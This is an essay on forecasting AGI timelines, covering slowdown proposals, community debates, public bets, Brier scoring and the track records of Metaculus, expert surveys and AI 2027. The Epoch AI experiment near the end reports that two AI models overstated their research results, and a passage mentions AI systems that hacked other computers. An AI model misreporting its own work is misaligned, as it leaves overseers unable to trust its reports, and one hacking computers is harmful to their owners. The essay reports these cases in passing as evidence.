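The estimate is most useful for comparing policies. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expected that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid improvement would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommended for legislation, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three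 and a half to five months. That calculation generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In both cases the delay is roughly one waiting period at the first milestone and two by the second, because a model that starts work late also delays its successor. The six-week delay to training happens only once, so it doesn't accumulate in this way.

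The AI Futures Project wanted a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate for Anthropic's measure helped its case. It wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international agreement, particularly with China. Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He and the forecasters both thought AI might soon automate much of its own development, so a difference in timelines explains little of this disagreement. They differed more about how long it would take to make AI safe. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and read Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. People who compare only their arrival dates don't discuss how much time they think making AI safe would take.

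### "Enough about AI timelines"

In a 2025 post called "Enough about AI timelines", the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argued that most new forecasts should not change anyone's plans. According to the post, people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, and should now be working on solutions. The leader also argued that any strategy that has to change with each new model is too fragile.

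According to the post, people keep asking about timelines because they want to have the "right" answer and because discussing them "feels like a game". The author was no longer sure what the dates referred to, since by their standards AI was basically AGI already. People also almost never measured timelines by the opportunities they had left to act, and the subject frightened newcomers without helping them decide what to do.

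The most practical complaint was about how people use a median. The author had seen people drop projects that might do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. These people overlooked that a four-year campaign may do useful work in its first two years, even if AI arrives before it ends, and that a median of 2028 leaves a 50% chance that AI comes later. The post gives no names or numbers, so it can't show how common these mistakes are, but they are easy to make if a person remembers only one year.

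The case for a pause depends more on the date than the post suggests. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years has a much stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of stopping now than someone who expects it in forty. The author had already settled on timelines short enough to justify a pause, so further changes in the estimate made little difference. The estimate matters more for someone who has not yet chosen a plan.

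One reader agreed that people plan too much around a median year but strongly disagreed that everyone already knew enough. The reader argued that narrower estimates would help people in AI safety choose a strategy, and that evidence-based forecasts had already alerted people in governments to the risks. The reader also noted that the models sometimes produce later dates than "the vibes coming out of the AI companies and Bay Area house parties". Karpathy's joke about those parties and the medians published in 2025 both fit this observation, which is a good reason to keep making the models.

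The PauseAI leader answered that detailed forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble about the numbers instead of facing the danger. The reader thought a specific forecast could have the opposite effect on people who vaguely felt that AI was inevitable and that they could do nothing about it. By then they were arguing mainly about whom to persuade. The PauseAI leader wanted to reach the public first and thought politicians would follow, while the reader cared more about persuading decision-makers who expect careful evidence.

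### A test of being serious

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter called timelines one of the "dividing lines" between close-knit groups in AI safety, and thought people had begun to defend a side on them as they do in politics. The commenter did not think anyone intended this. In their view, someone who thinks AGI may arrive in two years and will probably kill everyone finds it hard to stay calm, and the fear spreads through the group. The person they were answering, who had longer timelines, agreed and regretted writing so combatively.

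In June 2026, Richard Ngo made a sharper charge, that "taking AGI seriously" had become a test of being a serious and good person. Ngo worked on forecasting AI's capabilities and risks at OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold, so he knows both the subject and the people. Taylor had complained in 2019 that near dates attracted money. If Ngo is right, the pressure also reaches people who have no grant or job at stake, because most people want their friends to think well of them. Someone who doubts that AGI is close may then seem callous when they have only read the evidence differently.

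Ngo's charge is an insider's judgement about a culture, and showing that the culture changed anyone's estimate would take more evidence. People can also take AGI seriously without expecting it soon. Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, clearly cares about the subject, and his median for transformative AI is 2038. But a guest at a party can state a year in two seconds, while showing how seriously they have thought about the subject takes much longer, so listeners may be tempted to judge their seriousness by the year.

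### Comparisons with the end times

When a group treats a belief about the future as a sign of good character, outsiders may see a religion. In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026) called technology leaders' beliefs about the future an "eschatology", a theological term for beliefs about the end of the world. She argued that these beliefs were shaping how companies developed AI behind closed doors. The rabbi at the 2023 house party had noticed something similar.

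People inside the community make the comparison too. The leader of PauseAI US doubted that knowing "the day and the hour" really mattered, using a phrase from the Gospel of Matthew, in which Jesus tells his followers that nobody knows when the end will come. There are also hopeful versions. In *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, Oreskovic (2026) found Ray Kurzweil, now 78, optimistic about reaching "longevity escape velocity" by 2032. At that point, medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining lives every year. Kurzweil would be about 84, so his date fits the pattern Pattie Maes described in 1993 rather well.

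The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are wrong. A warning that a technology might kill everyone will sound apocalyptic even if it is true. Unlike most prophets, forecasters also give probabilities and revise them in response to measurements. Gunasekaran gave a simpler reply at the picnic, where she said she saw plenty of reasons for caution "without even talking about the end of the world". She mentioned AI systems that had hacked other computers and people who had tried to use AI for espionage or to build weapons. People can check those reports whatever they believe about the future.

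People with religious beliefs about the end times don't necessarily side with the technologists either. The most crowded session at The Curve in 2025 was an interview with Joe Allen, who opposes AI and rejects the hope of using technology to transcend human limits. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser called Allen's outlook "somewhat apocalyptic Christian". Pariser thought Allen had made such an impression partly because he spoke in moral and spiritual terms that few others at the conference used.

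The most worrying part of the comparison is what it implies will happen when a date passes. Ord expected some people to dismiss the whole community if 2027 went by without incident, because *AI 2027* was widely known and had been widely reported as a precise prediction. He wrote that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining, though academics may hope they will treat it as a median.

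### Planning for a wide spread

Ord proposed in his 2026 essay "Broad Timelines" that most people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. He gave an early version as a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He first argued that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. A person who is confident anyway must believe that equally capable people with different information are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly.

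Ord also argued that many of the experts are much less certain than their reputations suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord split Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A politician who heard only "four years" would probably imagine three to five. Ord thought the politician would understand the forecast better if they believed Kokotajlo had no idea when AGI would arrive, though that would understate what he knew. Ord's own 80% range ran from 3 years to 100.

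A wide range of possible dates is no reason to pick the year one likes best. Ord compared a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty would be no better, because it will probably come only when AI is already transforming the world, too late for most useful preparations.

A made-up example shows how much relying on a single year can distort a decision. At the end of 2026, a funder is considering two projects that cost $5 million each. One would do $30 million worth of good after eight years, and the other would do $6 million worth after one year. Either project is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it finishes. The funder's median estimate for that arrival is the end of 2031, but there is a 35% chance that it comes after the end of 2034.

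| When transformative AI arrives | Chance | Value of eight-year project | Value of one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| In 1 to 5 years | 45% | $0 | $6 million |
| In 5 to 8 years | 15% | $0 | $6 million |
| After more than 8 years | 35% | $30 million | $6 million |
| Expected value | | $10.5 million | $5.7 million |

If the funder reduces this forecast to "2031", the eight-year project looks worthless because it would finish three years too late. Under the full forecast, it is worth more than twice its cost and is the better of the two. The 35% is a reasonable assumption, since even Kokotajlo, who was famous for his short timelines, gave a 37% chance that AI would arrive after January 2033, then about seven years away.

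One reader of Ord's essay accepted the wide range but thought most people should concentrate on the early part of it, and gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. Others had argued in 2019 that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives early. The reader added that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present. The near case is also more dangerous, so good work may make more difference there. Suppose the one-year project does three times as much good if AI arrives in one to five years. Its expected value rises to $11.1 million, slightly more than the eight-year project's. The funder's timelines have not changed, but the choice now depends on how much more useful the work is in the near case. Two funders who disagree about the eight-year project might therefore not find out why by comparing dates.

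Ord agreed that people should give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, and thought governments were doing far too little of this. But he suspected that professionals already working on AI risk had gone past hedging and were betting on short timelines. He guessed that if someone's best option before considering AI would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time once they allowed for AI. His list of undervalued work included founding organisations, training students and starting new research fields. He recalled that when Allan Dafoe told him ten years earlier about "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people, he hadn't known what Dafoe was talking about.

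Long-term work also has to suit a different world. By 2035 the United States might have had two more presidential elections, different companies might lead the industry, and China might have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord therefore wanted people to spend less time on daily news about which company was ahead, and to avoid saying things that would discredit them if AI came late.

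Readers found the advice easier to follow than to pass on. One had told friends that the "AI apocalypse" could well come between 2030 and 2040, which they found uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving three numbers, the 25%, 50% and 75% points, since American universities report applicants' test scores in a similar way. The first reader thought three numbers would only confuse most of their friends. A single year avoids that confusion, which helps explain why people keep using it even when they know better.

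### From "when" to "can we slow it down?"

Reports from The Curve suggest that the conversation among insiders changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 people there broadly agreed that progress would speed up and argued about how much. They generally thought AI able to improve itself was perhaps a few years away and perhaps much longer. In one session, *AI 2027*'s lead author and Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a "normal technology" that society will adopt gradually, looked for common ground. They agreed that the size of the coding tasks AI could do alone might quadruple within a year, and that there was a large gap between laboratory progress and use in the outside world. They disagreed about self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off if it ever happened.

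By October 2026, some sessions started from an assumed date. One panel, on monitoring and stopping self-improvement, opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of a company's code early in 2027 and set its research agenda by the end of the year. Another was premised on clearly superhuman AI being in use by the third quarter of 2027. Pariser found that most people he spoke to seemed to accept the first panel's timeline. They thought the self-improvement cycle would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.

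Many were also discussing how to change it. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top laboratories had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier" by developing ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The San Francisco picnic was about the same subject. Its organiser chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping their staff might meet there and "work out a deal".

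The change was only partial. People at The Curve in 2025 were already talking a lot about jobs, China, elections and children's use of chatbots. *Bending the Curve*, Mowshowitz's account of that conference, describes accelerationists and worried people mostly getting along and coordinating. For 2026, the organisers still named timelines first in their list of AI's most contentious topics. Pariser attended only some of the sessions in either year, and the picnic was advertised as a discussion of slowing down, so neither those sessions nor the picnic is a fair sample of what people in San Francisco talk about on an ordinary evening.

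The new question can also bring status. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who had signed with his real name. The organisers listed him by his online name, roon, because they "decided it's cooler". Questions of timing also soon returned. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, much of the discussion after the letter was about when it would be prudent to slow down.

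When people start a meeting by assuming a date, they argue about it less, but their plans depend on it more. A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory listened to a rival's plan for keeping AI under control and was disappointed that it was basically the same as their own. Every laboratory had a plan for the next 14 months, the friend told Pariser, "but nobody has a reasonable plan after that." Counting from October 2026, those 14 months end in December 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who were more confident than most, still saw a substantial chance that the most powerful systems they forecast would arrive later.

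## Bets, scores and track records since 2017

At the end of 2027, people will be able to compare what the AI Futures Project and its critics expected of that year with what happened. Forecasting depends on such checks. A forecaster writes down an event, a deadline, a probability and resolution criteria, which are the conditions that decide whether the event has happened. After the deadline, somebody scores the forecast and adds the result to the forecaster's record. A person who says "2029" at a party gives a date but no defined event, probability or resolution criteria.

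### Scoring a forecast of AGI

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Mina gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Owen gives it 25%. If it arrives by then, Mina scores 0.09 and Owen scores 0.56, but if it doesn't, Mina scores 0.49 and Owen scores 0.06.

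| Forecaster | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mina (70%) | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.70² = 0.49 |
| Owen (25%) | 0.75² = 0.56 | 0.25² = 0.06 |

One result can't show who is the better forecaster, because either of them might be lucky. Over many questions, though, forecasters should expect better Brier scores if they report what they believe. If Owen believes 25% but says 70% to impress his friends, he should expect a score of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.19 he should expect if he says 25%. Someone with a public Brier score therefore risks making it worse by adjusting an estimate to suit the company, a risk that a party guest whose estimates aren't scored doesn't face.

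Nobody can score Mina or Owen until the two agree on what AGI is. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defined it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, use a stricter definition. Their system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, according to a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also needs expertise in several fields and robotic skills good enough for assembly work, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. If AI can do nearly every office job at the end of 2027 but robots are still clumsy, Mina scores 0.09 under Alexander's definition and 0.49 under Metaculus's.

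People using the same definition can still disagree about whether a model meets it. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader thought Anthropic's Fable model already met Alexander's definition. Another replied that it didn't, partly because it still got stuck in loops.

Ajeya Cotra had the same difficulty with a much narrower forecast. In January 2026 she gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write such a paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she called the result ambiguous but thought AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit". Her Brier score is 0.64 if the mathematics alone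 is enough, and 0.04 if it isn't and AI doesn't learn to write better by the end of the year.

### Three to one

Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his readers asked him to bet on the first estimate. At odds of 3 to 1, Alexander would gain $3,000 if AGI arrived by 2027 and lose $1,000 if it didn't. Someone who believes the chance is 25% would break even on average, since a quarter of $3,000 equals three-quarters of $1,000. They should be willing to accept the bet, but would need better odds to expect a profit.

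The reader wanted to settle the bet by looking at employment, which he thought should be collapsing by the end of 2027 if Alexander was right. But Alexander had separately forecast the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that the gap would be under three years. Another reader multiplied the two figures and got a one in sixteen chance that AI would be doing half of these jobs by 2030. On that rough estimate, the fair odds are 15 to 1, and a person who accepted 3 to 1 would lose $750 on average. Alexander could therefore have refused the employment bet without contradicting his 25%.

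A third reader offered to bet $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027, then listed the terms to settle first: whether knowledge work included every job that needs knowledge, whether to count workers or types of job, what replacing somebody meant, and who would hold the money. Someone else asked how they would tell the effects of AI from those of an ordinary recession.

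Five people solved most of these problems in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records their terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. They agreed to use a named official data series and to measure growth from the previous peak. Without that second rule, an economy that shrank from 100 to 85 and recovered to 100 would count as having grown by almost 18%. They also agreed to wait for a later official estimate if growth came out between 14.5% and 15.5%, and to count only humans in the population, even if the government someday counts AI systems.

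The stakes imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but they don't reveal what each bettor believes, since someone who thinks the chance is 21% and someone who thinks it is 90% should both prefer MacAskill's side. The bet is precise partly because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, which is the question people ask at parties. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 but output doesn't soar until the late 2030s, so Moll and Ho would win even though AGI had arrived when he expected.

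Other bettors have relied on a trusted judge or a list of events. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between Karnofsky and the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI will transform the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan decides who won. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on longer timelines by naming several milestones. They win if no more than one happens by the end of 2029, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, so a single surprising success wouldn't make them lose.

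### Paying the pessimist first

Refusing a bet proves little if the winner would have no use for the money. The reader who offered $1,000 against $1 joked that by the time anybody won the $1,000, it might be worth less than ten bottle caps. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance but expects money to be half as useful to them afterwards, because goods are cheap or the world is in chaos. If they bet $1,000 at 3 to 1, the $3,000 prize is worth only $1,500 to them, and they lose $375 on average. They need 6 to 1 to break even. If they expect AGI to kill them, no odds would make the bet worthwhile. Adjusting the prize for inflation, as MacAskill and Moll did, protects its purchasing power but doesn't make up for money mattering less in a much richer world.

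Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect after winning, so Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 he made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans failed to align has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

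This bet concerns Yudkowsky's p(doom) over thirteen years, though people sometimes treat it as a bet on timelines. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at the end of that period. Yudkowsky would owe the $200 if AGI arrived in 2028 and took over most work but left everyone alive, or if AI didn't kill everyone until 2031.

Caplan thought of it mainly as a bet on interest rates. Money doubles in thirteen years at about 5.5% a year, so he would have had no reason to bet if he could have earned that much above inflation elsewhere. For Yudkowsky, the $100 is like a loan he doesn't have to repay if the world ends. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, he should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 35%. Someone with high-interest credit card debt would gain from the same terms even if they were certain humanity would survive.

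Yudkowsky also had a reason to bet other than profit. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and under the terms Caplan had to announce that Yudkowsky did not want the world destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities". Because only $100 was at stake and the terms included a joke, the bet is weak evidence of what either man believed, though both had already stated their views plainly.

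For years no one else would accept Caplan's terms. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn eventually did, taking $250 and agreeing to repay $500 in 2030. Larger stakes would be more informative, but the optimist would then have to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay them.

### Crowds and experts

Metaculus collects and combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Barnett (2020) posted the site's main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. The Decoder reported that the crowd's estimate fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 over a single year in the early 2020s. The estimate has since moved in both directions.

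| When | Metaculus estimate for AGI |
|---|---|
| About early 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| 4 September 2026 | February 2033 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 |

The early 2025 forecast on Metaculus put the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038, and all the later estimates fall well inside that range. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported the September figure. By late 2026 the crowd's estimate had returned to April 2030, which was then less than three and a half years away instead of about five.

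Nobody can yet say whether these dates were too early or too late, because AGI by this definition hasn't arrived. If the current estimate is roughly right, the estimate of 2057 was far too late. The crowd's forecasts aren't fully independent of those by well-known forecasters. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors affecting the question, and both groups pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. They may have learned from the same events or from each other. A less demanding Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, will resolve sooner. Its median forecast was 11 December 2026 in late 2024, but had moved to August 2027 by October 2025.

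People can already check some forecasts from expert surveys, and most of the notable errors were dates set too late. The main exception is Katja Grace's 2016 survey of 352 experts. Alexander reviewed it in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and was amazed by its accuracy. For example, the experts expected AI to be able to write high school history essays by 2023. They were also 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't, so that forecast was too early. Alexander was less impressed by the 2022 survey. In the 2023 edition, respondents gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding agents could do that sort of job by 2026, so the estimate was slightly too late.

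The errors about mathematics were larger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 0.95, close to the worst possible.

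The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science between August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

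The experts thought a solution more likely than not, and their forecast scores a respectable 0.16. But if they thought the chance was the same every year, they gave only about 7% to a solution by November 2026. That figure is a guess, because they may have expected the chance to rise or fall over time. It is still fair to call the forecast late, since the solution came with most of the allowed time remaining.

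### Grading the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who publish predictions about the next year or two have erred in both directions. Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", reviews such predictions every year on LessWrong under the name jessicata. She graded eleven predictions about 2025 and found that eight overestimated progress. One person had expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best result she found was 37.2%. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Only Taylor herself clearly underestimated progress. In 2023 she had set a word puzzle and thought AI might well solve it, but would probably still fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy.

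As Taylor acknowledged, her list favours bold claims, so most forecasters may not share its bias. The older public predictions that AI Impacts studied were similarly skewed. Taylor also had to interpret vague statements, such as Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. She judged this false "in the relevant sense", and her readers argued about whether he meant all code, useful code or code at Anthropic.

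The website AI Digest avoided part of this problem by asking everyone in its survey the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the survey's 421 respondents with the actual outcomes.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
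| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Early |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Late |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | Late |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Late |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Early |

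Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey listed an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 scored slightly worse on one-year questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test results and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly over how closely progress on such tests tracks progress towards AGI. A good record on one-year questions therefore shows that a forecaster is careful, but it is much weaker evidence that their AGI date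 is right.

*AI 2027* also made testable predictions, and most of its errors were in predicting things too early. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By mid-2025, the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, but its revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

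The 65% depended on how they combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all fifteen would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. In August Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise, dropped some predictions that had expired and got 70 to 90%. They also recorded a clear miss, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, as it did in the scenario. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published enough detail for others to calculate the average differently.

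In 2026, Cotra instead underestimated AI progress. In January she had made ten forecasts in five areas, giving AI an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each area that year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. By August she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic's Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about fifty hours. But she could find no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to plan a wedding for a hundred guests. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she would not automatically move her larger forecasts earlier, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also unusually easy for AI.

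*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. It lists three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as wrong: that freely available models would fade. It also states what evidence would alter each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standards later.

Forecasters can also be too sure of their dates, whether those dates are early or late. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For each, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer, so a well-calibrated reader should miss about three. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) found the ranges too narrow, before most of the answers were known. Overconfidence can show up this early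 because if one reader says 10 to 20 and another says 30 to 40, at least one of them must be wrong. People who ask only for a single year will not notice it, because a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

The annual State of AI Report has one of the longer track records. It has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The forecasts came without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether this is good. Getting half of your predictions right is impressive if you gave each a 20% chance, but poor if you gave each 90%.

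### A proof and a failed experiment

A deadline can distort a forecaster's score. In 2024 Aidan McLau, one of the people in Taylor's review, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, and he scored 0.36, where lower is better. Somebody who gave it 1% because they expected no solution before 2050 would have scored almost zero, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, eleven months after the deadline.

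Asking forecasters for a probability at more than one deadline corrects this. Suppose an optimist had given 60% by the end of 2025 and 90% by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given 1% and 3%. The optimist's scores add up to 0.37 and the sceptic's to 0.94, because the optimist was wrong about the first deadline but much closer about when the proof would come.

People with short timelines can reasonably cite the proof. In 2026 AI proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, and did so much sooner than the experts' forecast suggested. People with longer timelines can reply that proving a theorem isn't the same as doing every kind of intellectual work. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of AGI that supports them. He wanted a system that could "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", not only prove existing conjectures, and thought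 this was perhaps three to five years away.

They can also cite an experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because they already knew about the method.

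This failure is more relevant to the AI Futures Project's forecast than the proof is, because the group expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. A computer can also check each step of a proof, which it can't do for much research. But the failure doesn't refute METR's estimate that AI has sharply accelerated progress at Anthropic. AI can make researchers much faster by writing their code and running their experiments, even if people still have most of the new ideas.

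How much either result should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose that in 2025 a person with short timelines had given the Riemann proof a 20% chance by the end of 2026, and a person with long timelines had given it 5%. The proof would be four times as likely on the first person's view, so it should move a listener considerably towards short timelines. If the two had also given Epoch AI's models an 80% and a 95% chance of failing, respectively, the failure would favour long timelines, but only by a factor of about 1.2.

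If both had given the proof a 5% chance, it would surprise them equally and would not help a listener choose between them. Few people wrote such numbers down in advance, so people who predict early dates and people who predict late ones can each decide afterwards that the result they like was the one that mattered. MacAskill and Moll did write theirs down for one event, but they may have to wait until early 2034 to find out who won.
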